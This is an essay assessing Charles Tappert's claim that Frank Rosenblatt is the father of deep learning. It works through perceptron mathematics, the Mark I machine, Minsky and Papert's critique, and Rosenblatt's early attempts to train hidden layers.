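# Charles Tappert's case for Frank Rosenblatt as the father of deep learning

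## Rosenblatt's perceptron and what counts as deep learning

Frank Rosenblatt (1928–1971) was an American psychologist who invented the perceptron, a family of artificial neural networks that learn by correcting their errors. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, and learns by changing its weights. Deep learning means training networks in which several successive layers learn. Charles Tappert, a computer scientist at Pace University who had published with Rosenblatt in 1963, argued that Rosenblatt was the father of deep learning in a December 2019 conference paper, "Who Is the Father of Deep Learning?" Whether Tappert is right depends largely on which parts of a perceptron learn.

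Rosenblatt received a doctorate from Cornell University in 1956 and went to work at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. The US Office of Naval Research funded perceptron research there from July 1957, and from September 1959 it also funded a programme he directed on Cornell's Ithaca campus. His aims were those of a psychologist, and he wrote in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He was also irritated when people took "perceptron" for the name of a machine. When they asked how Perceptron was performing, he was tempted to reply, "Very well, thank you, and how are Neutron and Electron behaving?" He died in a boating accident on his forty-third birthday.

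Rosenblatt used "perceptron" to mean any network of sensory, association and response units whose connection strengths depend on the network's past activity. Textbooks now often use the word for a single trainable threshold unit, which corresponds only to the last stage of the networks he built, and the two meanings still cause confusion.

### How a three-layer perceptron works

The basic version has three layers. Sensory units, or S-units, receive the input: each emits a 1 if the light falling on it exceeds a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. Association units, or A-units, form the middle layer, which is now called a hidden layer because it lies between input and output. Each A-unit adds up the signals from the S-units wired to it, some positive (excitatory) and some negative (inhibitory), and switches on if the total reaches its threshold. A response unit, or R-unit, then adds up the weights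 of the A-units that are on and gives the answer. In symbols, with $s_i$ for the S-units and $a_j$ for the A-units:

$$a_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i c_{ij}\, s_i \ge \theta_j, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$r = +1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_j v_j\, a_j > t, \ \text{ otherwise } -1$$

The connections $c_{ij}$ from S-units to A-units stay fixed. Rosenblatt usually drew them at random, because he wanted to study whole classes of networks and to have their behaviour come from learning rather than from clever wiring. Only the weights $v_j$, from the A-units to the R-unit, change with training. (Rosenblatt's simplest R-unit has a threshold $t$ of zero and leaves a sum of exactly zero undecided.)

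The exclusive-or (XOR) problem shows what the middle layer contributes. The R-unit should switch on when exactly one of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is on. Suppose the inputs go straight to the R-unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The unit must stay off for (0, 0), so its threshold $t$ satisfies $t \ge 0$. Each input alone must switch it on, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \ge t$, so the unit also switches on for (1, 1), where it should stay off. Therefore, no choice of weights computes XOR without a middle layer. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

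Three A-units remove the difficulty. Let the first copy $x_1$ and the second copy $x_2$. Give the third an excitatory connection from each input and a threshold of 2, so that it switches on only when both inputs are on ($x_1$ AND $x_2$). With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a response threshold of 0.5, the R-unit gets all four cases right:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | Weighted sum | R-unit (on if sum > 0.5) | XOR |
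|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on | on |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off | off |

Nobody has to choose those weights by hand. Under Rosenblatt's error-correction rule the weights stay as they are after a correct response. After a wrong one, every weight from an active A-unit moves by the same step $\eta$ towards the desired response $d$, which is +1 for on and −1 for off:

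$$v_j \leftarrow v_j + \eta\, d\, a_j \quad \text{only when } r \ne d$$

The XOR network starts with all three weights at zero, uses a step of 1, and receives (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in turn. The R-unit wrongly stays off for (1, 0), so the first weight rises to 1. The same happens to the second weight at (0, 1). At (1, 1) the sum is 2, the unit wrongly switches on, and all three weights drop by 1, to 0, 0 and −1. The second round goes the same way and ends at 0, 0 and −2. In the third round the first two weights rise to 1 again, and (1, 1) gives a sum of zero, so the unit correctly stays off. After eight corrections the weights are 1, 1 and −2, and they stay there.

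Correcting only errors matters because a network that also adjusts its weights after correct answers can start with a perfect solution and lose it. Rosenblatt also analysed a rule of this kind, which pushes the weights towards the right answer every time a pattern is shown. If two patterns of opposite classes share an A-unit and one appears ten times as often as the other, the common pattern gradually shifts the shared weight in its favour until the network misclassifies the rare one.

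### What the first and fourth theorems guarantee

Rosenblatt's first theorem is that, for any set of on-off inputs, there is a three-layer perceptron that can sort the input patterns into two classes in every possible way, given the right weights. He proved it by constructing one. It has an A-unit for each possible pattern, with an excitatory connection from every point that is on in that pattern and an inhibitory connection from every point that is off. Each A-unit's threshold equals its number of excitatory connections, so it switches on only for its own pattern. Any sorting can then be produced by setting the weight from each A-unit to +1 or −1 according to the class of its pattern.

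Covering every image on a retina of $n$ points takes $2^n$ A-units, or about $10^{120}$ for 400 points, as Kirdin, Sidorov and Zolotykh observe in *Rosenblatt's First Theorem and Frugality of Deep Learning* (2022). Rosenblatt called this construction uneconomical and of little practical interest. He meant it to establish that no classification is impossible in principle. He left readers to check that a system with less "depth" (the word and the quotation marks are his), in which S-units connect directly to the R-unit, cannot do as much. XOR is the smallest example of a classification that such a system cannot make. Rosenblatt also showed that, for any perceptron of practical size, at least one way of sorting the patterns has no solution once they outnumber the A-units.

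The fourth theorem concerns learning. If a solution exists for a given perceptron, and every pattern keeps coming back, then the error-correction rule finds a solution after a finite number of corrections, from any starting weights and in any order of presentation. The proof follows a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount at every correction but cannot fall below a certain floor, so the corrections must run out. For weights that start at zero and a response threshold of zero, the number of corrections is at most

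$$\frac{nM}{\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of patterns, $M$ is the largest number of A-units that any one pattern switches on, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that becomes small when the two classes switch on nearly the same A-units. Rosenblatt warned that such bounds are poor estimates. For the three non-blank XOR patterns the formula allows 33 corrections, and a run in the order used above needs 11. He was candid about the proof's history too: his first version was not rigorous, and the published one owed much to H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph and H. Kesten.

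The two theorems don't show how a machine could learn its hidden layer. In the proof of the first, a designer who already has a list of every pattern wires the A-units by hand. The fourth theorem takes the A-units as given and applies only if they allow a solution, since the training rule changes only the weights into the R-unit. If the XOR network loses its AND unit and goes through the same training, the two remaining weights go from 0, 0 to 1, 0, then to 1, 1, then back to 0, 0, and they repeat this cycle forever. Each correction follows the rule, but none can create the missing unit. Kirdin and colleagues therefore treat a sensible choice of A-units as a separate problem that the first theorem leaves open.

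### The Mark I

Random wiring was Rosenblatt's practical answer to that problem, and the Mark I, the machine his group built in Buffalo, used it on a modest scale. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes 400 S-units (light-sensitive resistors in a 20 by 20 grid behind a camera lens), 512 A-units and 8 R-units. Technicians plugged the connections from S-units to A-units into large boards by hand, following a pseudo-random list printed by an IBM 704 computer. If all 512 A-units were in use, each could have at most 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory connections. The manual advises against frequent rewiring because it was slow and hard on the sockets.

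The machine stored everything it learned in 512 potentiometers (variable resistors), one for each A-unit. Small electric motors turned them at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. To correct errors, the operator showed the camera a pattern, switched the machine to respond, noted which R-units were wrong and threw a switch beside each of them. A voltage then drove the motors of the active A-units until the answer flipped, while the operator checked progress every few seconds.

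The laboratory first showed the Mark I in public on 23 June 1960, according to *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory*, an entry in the archival directory SNAC. The entry adds that claims made for the machine and its successors later proved exaggerated. Commercial machines could already read printed letters, as Rosenblatt's former doctoral student George Nagy recalled in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* (2011). The Mark I was new because it learned to tell letters apart by having its mistakes corrected.

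### Deep learning, credit assignment and backpropagation

In the Mark I, it is easy to decide what to change after an error, because the only adjustable weights lead directly into the R-unit that gave the wrong answer, and the active ones all move in the same direction. The decision becomes difficult if the connections into the A-units can also change, because there is no specified correct output for each A-unit. When the final output is wrong, the cause may be an A-unit that should have been off, another that should have been on, or the final weights. Working out which weights caused an error, and how each should change, is called the credit assignment problem.

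Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, defines deep learning as accurate credit assignment across many successive stages of computation. One stated aim of the survey is to assign credit among researchers, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that familiarity with his own group's work probably biases him, but his measure of depth is precise enough to apply to anyone's network. For a chain of connections from input to output, depth is the number of layers from the one that the first trainable weight leads into up to the output. This count excludes fixed layers before that point and includes fixed layers after it, though Schmidhuber mentions the alternative of counting only the connections that can change.

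By this measure the three-layer perceptron has a depth of 1, the same as a single threshold unit with no hidden layer. If its first set of connections also learned, the depth would be 2. How much depth makes learning "deep" is a matter of convention. Schmidhuber asked specialists and got no conclusive answer, while *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) reports that most researchers require more than 2. The term is later than Rosenblatt: Rina Dechter brought it into machine learning in 1986, and Igor Aizenberg applied it to neural networks in 2000. Here it means training networks in which several successive layers learn, with no set number of layers, so that the hidden layers find their own features, such as the AND unit that had to be supplied in the XOR example.

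The usual method for doing this is backpropagation, which *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) describes as gradient descent that uses the chain rule of calculus to carry the error from the outer layers to the inner ones. Each unit needs a smooth response function $f$ in place of an on-off threshold. For an output unit $k$, compute an error signal $\delta_k$: the difference between actual and desired output, multiplied by the slope of $f$ at the unit's current input. A hidden unit $j$ then gets its signal from the units it feeds, in proportion to the weights $w_{jk}$ that join them:

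$$\delta_j = f'(\text{net}_j) \sum_k w_{jk}\, \delta_k$$

Here $\text{net}_j$ is the total input to unit $j$. Each weight into the hidden unit changes by $-\eta\,\delta_j x_i$, where $x_i$ is the signal arriving along that connection, and the same calculation repeats for each earlier layer. This doesn't work with Rosenblatt's threshold units, because a step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. As a result, $\delta_j$ is zero and the hidden weights never change. Nagy found no indication that Rosenblatt ever considered gradient descent on a squared error.

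Extra layers can make a network much smaller even when they are not trained. Kirdin and colleagues took a puzzle in which tangled paths lead from $n$ people to $n$ objects through $L$ stages, and wired two networks by hand to solve it. The shallow network, based on Rosenblatt's first theorem, needs $(n!)^L$ hidden units, one for every possible drawing. The deep one follows the paths stage by stage and needs $(2L-1)n^2$ units in total. For five people and five stages, the shallow network needs about 25 billion hidden units, compared with 225 units in the deep one.

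Counting every layer would credit Rosenblatt with a hidden layer in the Mark I and more in his later four-layer and five-layer networks, but it would give the same credit to a network whose hidden layers someone wired by hand or at random. Counting only the layers that learn distinguishes deep learning from training a single threshold unit, and the Mark I has one such layer.

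## Tappert's argument and Cornell's claim that the perceptron came too soon

Charles Tappert knew the perceptron firsthand. According to his curriculum vitae at Pace University, he earned a master's and a doctorate in electrical engineering at Cornell, then spent 25 years at IBM. He worked first on speech recognition, under government contracts that led IBM to set up its speech research group. From 1972 he also worked on handwriting, and he led the development of the recogniser in IBM's pen-operated ThinkPad. His patents from that period mostly concern comparing handwriting with stored prototypes, so he isn't claiming to have invented deep learning himself.

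Pace University's *The 15th Annual Michael L. Gargano Student-Faculty Research Day* (2017) identifies Rosenblatt as Tappert's dissertation advisor. As a former student, Tappert may know about work that outsiders overlook, since much of what Rosenblatt's group did is in technical reports that few people read. He may also be generous in crediting a teacher who died at 43, before he could defend his place in the field's history.

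Others in the circle felt the same loyalty, and on 6 May 2011 former students dedicated a small symposium at Pace to Rosenblatt's achievements. Nagy prepared a list of milestones for it, which includes the error-correction rule and its convergence proof, learning without labels, selective attention, and multilayer learning of speech sounds and words. Nagy also suggested, with a question mark after each, that Rosenblatt had anticipated Hopfield nets, in which every unit feeds the others, and simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse. He did not add backpropagation, which he said was usually credited to Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho in 1969.

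### The 1963 study

Tappert's paper with Rosenblatt appeared in Rosenblatt's *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2* (1963), a report of the Cornell research programme. The two men wanted to know which kind of A-unit works best when the wiring is random and fixed. Their test problem was to tell $r$ vertical lines from $r$ horizontal ones, all one point thick, on a retina of $r$ by $r$ points. Each A-unit had $x$ excitatory connections, $y$ inhibitory ones and a threshold $\theta$, with at most 20 connections in total.

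They calculated, without training a network, how strong the correct signal to the R-unit would be relative to its random variation after each line had appeared once. They assumed the rule that adjusts weights after every pattern, whether or not the response was correct, because nobody had a comparable analysis of the error-correction rule.

The calculation is short if $\theta$ is more than half of $x$. Two parallel lines share no points, so an A-unit cannot then respond to both. Let $Q$ be the probability that an A-unit responds to a given line. Since the row and the column of a random connection are independent, the unit responds to both of two crossing lines with probability $Q^2$. Training on a line of one class adds 1 to the weight of each A-unit that responds to it, and training on a line of the other class subtracts 1. A single A-unit therefore contributes a signal of 1 if it responds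 to the test line and to none of the $r$ lines that cross it, and 0 otherwise. Its expected signal is

$$E = Q - rQ^2$$

and, because the signal is always 0 or 1, its variance is $E - E^2$. The measure of performance, the squared expectation divided by the variance, comes to $E/(1-E)$. It is largest when $Q = 1/(2r)$.

On a 5 by 5 retina, the ideal A-unit thus responds to any given line one time in ten. A unit with three excitatory connections and a threshold of 2 comes very close. Each connection has a one-in-five chance of landing on the line, so at least two of the three do so with probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$. This was also the best setting that Rosenblatt and Tappert found in their tables, which cover lower thresholds as well:

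| Retina | Excitatory connections | Inhibitory connections | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 × 20 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| 63 × 63 | 15 | 5 | 2 |

A small change can greatly alter the best setting. If the threshold on the smallest retina rises from 2 to 3, the best A-unit has 11 excitatory and 9 inhibitory connections instead of 3 and 0. But other settings usually perform almost as well as the best one. On the largest retina, with a threshold of 2, 35 of the 57 calculated settings came within 5 per cent of the best.

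Rosenblatt and Tappert saw in a smaller example why one kind of A-unit may not be enough. The example uses the three non-blank XOR patterns and allows only two A-units. The only pair that works has one unit that responds to all three patterns and another that responds only when both inputs are on. Two units with the same settings form this pair only by luck, but it is almost certain if one has many excitatory connections and a low threshold, and the other has a threshold equal to its large number of excitatory connections. Rosenblatt and Tappert concluded that in a general-purpose perceptron it matters more to diversify the A-units than to optimise them for one problem. They presented this work as only a beginning, and withdrew some of Rosenblatt's earlier conclusions about the best settings.

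This is good work on a real problem, but it doesn't help the case for Rosenblatt much. Although it makes random wiring more likely to produce a useful hidden layer, that layer still doesn't learn.

### The claim and the Turing Award

In May 2017, Pace University dedicated its annual research day to Rosenblatt. Tappert organised the day and argued that Rosenblatt was the "father of deep learning", a title for which Pace noted there were quite a few candidates. Tappert's conference paper followed in December 2019. According to a 2024 version of Wikipedia's *Deep learning* article, the paper's central claim is that Rosenblatt had already worked out and studied "all of the basic ingredients" of modern deep learning.

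There is a strong case that Rosenblatt had most of the ingredients of deep learning by 1962. He had layered networks that learned from labelled examples by adjusting their weights, a convergence proof for the error-correction rule, and tests of the idea in hardware and simulation. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who has no stake in Cornell's reputation, traces the origins of deep learning to the perceptron in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He finds Rosenblatt's simple paradigm at the core of today's much larger networks, though he adds that the transition was not smooth.

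The word "all" makes the claim hard to defend. The same Wikipedia passage says the basic perceptron's hidden layer had random weights that did not learn, but it also mentions a four-layer version in which the last two layers did. If learned hidden features are a basic ingredient, the Mark I can't support the claim, so it has to rest on Rosenblatt's less familiar multilayer networks.

In March 2019, nine months before the paper, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. ACM (2019) announced it under the heading "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution", and Vanian (2019) called them godfathers in *Eye on A.I.— Celebrating the Godfathers of Deep Learning*. Tappert had been making his argument for almost two years by then, so the award cannot have prompted it. ACM gave the award for the breakthroughs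 that made deep networks a critical part of computing, so someone who thinks "father" means the person who started the line of research can accept the award and still agree with Tappert.

### Four explanations for the delay

Cornell's version of the case is about timing. Its 2019 article has the title "Professor's perceptron paved the way for AI – 60 years too soon". Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, gives a more limited defence in Smithsonian Magazine. The magazine describes a demonstration in which the machine took George Harrison of the Beatles for a woman because of his shaggy hair, and the researcher flipped a switch marked "wrong". It identifies the real limitation as the perceptron's resemblance to a single neuron, which Weinberger calls "very impressive, given the hardware they had". ("Single neuron" fits only the part of the Mark I that learned, one R-unit at a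 time.)

Cornell's claim that the perceptron came "too soon" suggests that the idea was ready but the world around it was not. Whether this is true depends on what held the perceptron back.

Although slow computers are the obvious reason to think the perceptron came too soon, the computers of the time were good enough to study perceptrons. Sejnowski points out that perceptron learning needs arithmetic with real numbers, which digital computers of the 1950s did inefficiently. But according to Nagy, most of the significant results came from simulations on large general-purpose computers, while most of the navy's money went into building special machines. A faster computer would have allowed more A-units, but they would still have been fixed.

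Computer speed became decisive once people could train hidden layers. According to Wikipedia, Matthew Brand reported in 1987 that gradient descent could train 12-layer networks but took impractically long on the computers of the day. He proposed giving the early layers fixed random weights and training a single layer on top, which is close to what Rosenblatt had done. In 1989, a network that read handwritten postcodes took three days to train. In 2009, Andrew Ng found that graphics processors could make deep learning about a hundred times faster.

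The shortage of data mattered little for the line problem of 1963, which needed only $2r$ patterns, 126 on the largest retina, all generated by a simple rule. It would have mattered more for photographs or recorded speech. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, describes datasets and benchmarks as pivotal in bringing pattern recognition back to the centre of the field from the 1980s. Around 2009, speech researchers found that with enough training data they could drop a layer-by-layer preparation stage and get much lower error rates from plain backpropagation, so this gain also went to networks whose hidden layers could learn.

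The perceptron was incomplete, rather than premature, in that Rosenblatt's group had no dependable method for training those layers. Faster computers and more data would not have supplied one. It was not too early to develop such a method, since Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a working one for deep networks in 1967.

Twenty-seven years passed between the perceptron's press launch in 1958 and 1985, when David Rumelhart and colleagues published their experiments with backpropagation. Another 27 passed before a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a significant margin in 2012. A lack of computing power and data explains much of the second delay but rather little of the first, for which the usual alternative explanation is damage to the perceptron's reputation.

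### The publicity of 1958

The Office of Naval Research and Rosenblatt announced the perceptron at a press conference in 1958. The Mark I was not yet working, and the demonstration at the time used an IBM 704, which learned in 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *A brief history of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2021) describes this experiment as if it had been run on the Mark I.

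*RcTorch* (2022), a software paper that includes a short history of neural networks, collects press reports about the perceptron. The *New York Times* reported that the navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its own existence". It also reported Rosenblatt's suggestion that perceptrons might go to the planets as mechanical explorers. The *New Yorker* called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

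Some of these claims came from Rosenblatt himself. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that there would soon be a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". Two years later, however, the Mark I needed an operator to tell it which of its answers were wrong. He was more careful in front of scientists, according to *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023), which attributes his colleagues' frustration to the flourish with which he presented his work to the media.

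At first the publicity seems not to have harmed funding. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the perceptron's best-known critics, recalling that perhaps a hundred groups soon took up the model. In July 1963 Rosenblatt's own programme had a staff of about twenty and money from the navy and the National Science Foundation. But the publicity set a standard that no machine of the 1960s could meet. The same review therefore attributes the first "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, jointly to the publicity and to Minsky and Papert's book.

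### Minsky and Papert's book

Minsky and Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Short histories, including those in *RcTorch* and by Toosi and colleagues, reduce the book to its point that a perceptron with no hidden layer can't compute XOR, which Rosenblatt already knew. The book's more damaging results are about perceptrons with a layer of fixed A-units, each connected to only part of the retina.

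Parity is the clearest case. The R-unit must switch on when an odd number of the retina's $n$ points are lit, and XOR is the two-point version. Suppose some set of weights works and no A-unit connects to more than $m$ points. Moving the points around doesn't change how many are lit, so the network still works after any rearrangement of its wiring, and the average of the R-unit's weighted sum over all rearrangements works too. This average depends only on $k$, the number of lit points.

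An A-unit's on-off output can always be written as a sum of products of its inputs: "at least one of two", for instance, is $s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2$. Over all rearrangements, a product of $j$ inputs averages

$$\frac{k(k-1)\cdots(k-j+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-j+1)}$$

which is a polynomial in $k$ of degree $j$. The averaged sum is therefore a polynomial of degree at most $m$. To get parity right it must be above the threshold at $k = 1, 3, 5, \dots$ and not above it at $k = 0, 2, 4, \dots$, so it has to cross the threshold $n$ times. A polynomial of degree $m$ can do so at most $m$ times. Hence $m$ must be at least $n$, and some A-unit must connect to every point on the retina.

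The Mark I's retina had 400 points, and with all the machine's A-units in use, each could have at most 30 connections. No wiring or training could have enabled it to compute parity over the whole retina. This limit doesn't apply to the network in Rosenblatt's first theorem, since each of its A-units connects to every point, but that network needs an impossible number of A-units. Adding layers requires far fewer units. One small XOR network can combine two points, another can combine that answer with a third point, and so on, with no unit needing more than a few connections. The parity result is thus a fairly good argument for depth, but it doesn't show how to train a deep network, which was the problem Rosenblatt already had.

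How far the book caused the delay is harder to settle. *The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, names scientific rivalry as a key reason the perceptron took half a century to succeed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* says the field's dominant narrative is that the book had a chilling effect, and notes that Minsky and Papert themselves described this as one popular version of events. They argued that progress had already stalled for lack of theory.

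The chronology gives them some support. In the seven years between *Principles of Neurodynamics* and the book, Rosenblatt's group did not find a general way to train hidden layers. His interests were also shifting toward the biology of the brain, a natural course for a psychologist who had wanted a brain model all along. The 1963 volume lists forthcoming reports on the biochemistry of neural transmitters and the theory of biological memory, and he later experimented on rats in search of the chemical basis of learning.

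Funding was also getting tighter for reasons unrelated to perceptrons. Toosi and colleagues attribute the cuts to inflated expectations and to two official reports, the American ALPAC report of 1966 and the British Lighthill report of 1973. They say the reports mainly attacked neural networks. That is wrong for ALPAC at least, which was about machine translation and came out three years before *Perceptrons*. But work on statistical learning continued through the 1970s in Soviet journals and in those of the IEEE, the American electrical engineers' institute.

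The book probably made neural networks a worse career choice in the United States, and may well have slowed the search for a training method after 1969. But it can't explain why Rosenblatt lacked one before then. Of the four explanations, the lack of a training method best accounts for the first 27 years, with the loss of money and reputation prolonging the wait towards the end.

### How the title spread

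Writers now use the title "father of deep learning" without giving the argument for it. Toosi and colleagues, who work mostly in medical imaging, cite Tappert in calling Rosenblatt "a father of deep learning", but in the same passage they describe the perceptron as a single-layer network. If that description were complete, it would be a reason to withhold the title. One sentence on Oregon State University's course page *Exploration 2.1* combines Tappert's title with Cornell's headline figure, describing Rosenblatt as "sometimes called the father of deep learning" and his work as about 60 years ahead of its time.

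Such repetitions add little independent support. Even Pace's 2017 statement that Rosenblatt "is also considered" the father of deep learning comes from a report on the event that Tappert organised. Wikipedia's article on Rosenblatt also repeats the title. However, the history passage of its deep learning article, which once introduced Rosenblatt with Tappert's claim, no longer names Tappert.

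## What Rosenblatt's multilayer networks could learn

The claim that Rosenblatt had "all of the basic ingredients" is based on his larger networks. By 1963 he had described several with a hidden layer that learned.

A three-layer perceptron can perform any classification if it has enough A-units. But Rosenblatt pointed out in *Principles of Neurodynamics* that one trained to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its retina has to learn the task again for the lower half. He hoped that more layers would let it generalise, and so learn faster from fewer examples. Adding layers of random, fixed connections would not achieve this. His colleague R. D. Joseph had calculated that such a network, even with the number of connections tuned at each layer, eventually responds to two nearly identical patterns as if they had nothing in common.

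### A hidden layer that learned from sequences

Rosenblatt, Block and Knight developed a four-layer perceptron that exploits the continuity of the physical world. Objects rarely vanish from one moment to the next, so two images that often follow each other are probably views of the same thing.

Fixed connections lead from the S-units to a first layer of A-units. Each of these has a fixed connection to a partner in a second layer of A-units, strong enough to switch the partner on by itself. It also has adjustable connections to the whole second layer, which start at zero. If $a_i$ is a first-layer unit and $b_j$ a second-layer unit, the weight $u_{ij}$ between them changes at each step by

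$$\Delta u_{ij} = \eta\, a_i(t)\, b_j(t+1) - \lambda\, u_{ij}$$

The connection from one unit to another grows when the first is on for one pattern and the second is on for the next, and every connection slowly decays. If pattern 2 regularly follows pattern 1, then pattern 1 eventually switches on the second-layer units that belong to pattern 2. A response taught for one pattern then carries over to the other. The weights from the second layer to the R-unit are trained separately, usually by error correction.

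Rosenblatt calculated the effect for four patterns. Patterns 1 and 2 share no points on the retina, while patterns 1 and 3 share half their points. The network repeatedly receives a run in which 1 and 2 alternate, followed by a run in which 3 and 4 alternate. At first no second-layer unit responds to both 1 and 2. With a suitable ratio of growth to decay, 14 per cent of the units come to respond to both, while the proportion responding to both 1 and 3 stays at 3.4 per cent. If growth is too strong, the two groups begin to merge.

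This network has two successive sets of connections that learn, so its depth is 2 by Schmidhuber's measure. The hidden layer learns without labels and the output layer learns with them, an approach that deep-learning researchers also used later. However, the hidden layer receives no information about errors. In another of Rosenblatt's examples, two patterns that often follow each other become indistinguishable, and this would happen even if the task were to tell them apart.

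In an analysis published in 1962, Block, Knight and Rosenblatt proved that, if each pair of successive patterns occurs with a fixed frequency, the signals passing through the adjustable connections rise steadily to a stable final level. Several readers objected that this did not cover a random sequence of patterns. Some thought the network would never settle, because a random sequence would eventually contain a disruptive run long enough to push it out of its stable state.

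Rosenblatt suggested that a weaker, probabilistic result should hold and asked the mathematician Harry Kesten to prove it. Kesten's proof opens the 1963 volume that Rosenblatt edited. It assumes that the probability of each pattern depends only on the one before. For any chosen time and margin of error, if each presentation changes the weights by a small enough amount, the network is very likely to be within that margin of its predicted state. The critics were right that a disruptive run will come eventually, but Kesten showed that it is unlikely to matter by any given time. The proof concerns whether the hidden layer settles and doesn't show that it settles on features useful for the task.

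Kesten also had to replace the all-or-nothing threshold with a response that rises gradually. Rosenblatt welcomed this as closer to real neurons.

### The "back-propagating" procedure

Rosenblatt also tried to train a hidden layer from errors. The 1962 book describes a "back-propagating error correction procedure", and the same heading appears in the report version that Rosenblatt completed in March 1961. The procedure applies to a three-layer perceptron in which both the connections from S-units to A-units and the final weights can change.

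Rosenblatt understood the credit assignment problem. He wanted to assign each A-unit its own error under a "local information rule", which allowed that error to depend only on the unit's own activity, the signals it received, the weights of its outgoing connections, and the errors of the units those connections led to.

As the programmer Carl Kesler ran it in simulations, the procedure has four steps:

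1. Show a pattern and compare each R-unit's response with the desired one.
2. Correct the final weights by the usual rule. If this puts the response right, stop.
3. Otherwise give each A-unit an error, starting from zero. If the unit is on and its weight pushes a wrong R-unit further wrong, subtract 1 with probability $p_1$. If it is off but would help, add 1 with probability $p_2$. If it is off and would not help, add 1 with probability $p_3$. If it is on and helping, leave it alone.
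4. Change every active connection into an A-unit by the same fixed step, upwards if its error is positive and downwards if it is negative.

The third probability sometimes switches on units that make the answer worse. Rosenblatt included it so that a network in which no A-units respond can start learning, and so that useful units are not permanently lost.

Rosenblatt made the corrections random because he had proved that fixed rules can fail. For example, a network with two inputs, two A-units and two R-units might have to switch on a different R-unit for each input. If all the weights start equal, both A-units are always in the same state and receive the same corrections, so they can never learn to respond differently. Chain-rule backpropagation has the same problem, which programmers avoid by starting from random weights.

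He also proved that the procedure finds a solution in finite time with probability 1 if some setting of the weights solves the problem, every pattern keeps recurring, and the final weights are limited in size. This improves on the fourth theorem because it covers networks whose existing A-units don't allow a solution. But the guarantee is weak because it puts no limit on how long the search may take. As Rosenblatt pointed out, changing every weight at random until the errors stop would also succeed eventually if the weights are bounded.

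Kesler's simulations show a modest benefit from letting the hidden connections change. The task was to tell horizontal from vertical bars, using 40 patterns. The networks were deliberately small, with only 20 A-units, and many would have had no solution if their hidden connections had stayed fixed. With fixed connections, networks with 50 connections to each A-unit did worse than networks with 4. When the connections could change, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the 50-connection networks overtook the others because more connections were available to select from. Networks with 4 connections improved little. If the hidden connections changed too readily, learning was slower than with no changes, because the A-units kept shifting while the final weights were still adapting to them.

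Rosenblatt also expected that hidden connections trained on several tasks with one kind of image would make a new task with similar images easier to learn. This is essentially what people now call transfer learning.

### How it differs from the chain rule

A small example shows how far the procedure is from modern backpropagation. Suppose an R-unit with a threshold of zero is wrongly off and stays off after the final weights change. Four A-units connect to it, with weights of +1, −2, +1 and −1, and the first two are on, so its input sums to −1.

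To apply the chain rule, let each unit's response be $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose slope is $f(1-f)$, and let "on" mean an output of 0.9 and "off" an output of 0.1. The R-unit then receives $0.9 - 1.8 + 0.1 - 0.1 = -0.9$ and outputs 0.289, but the target is 1. Its error signal is $(0.289 - 1) \times 0.289 \times 0.711 = -0.146$. Each A-unit has a slope of 0.09, so with a learning rate of 1, the weights on its active inputs change by $0.09 \times 0.146$, or about 0.013, times the A-unit's weight to the R-unit.

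| A-unit | State | Weight to R-unit | Rosenblatt's change to active incoming weights | Chain-rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | +1 | none | +0.013 |
| 2 | on | −2 | one step down, probability 0.9 | −0.026 |
| 3 | off | +1 | one step up, probability 0.3 | +0.013 |
| 4 | off | −1 | one step up, probability 0.1 | −0.013 |

Both methods pass information about the error backwards through the final weights, and they agree on the direction for the second and third units. Rosenblatt's procedure uses only the sign of a final weight, so it would treat the second unit the same way if its weight were −0.02. The chain rule also uses the weight's size, which shows how much each unit contributes to the error. A small enough step in the chain-rule direction always reduces the error on the current pattern, whereas a step of Rosenblatt's procedure may do nothing, or may switch on the fourth unit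 and make the sum worse.

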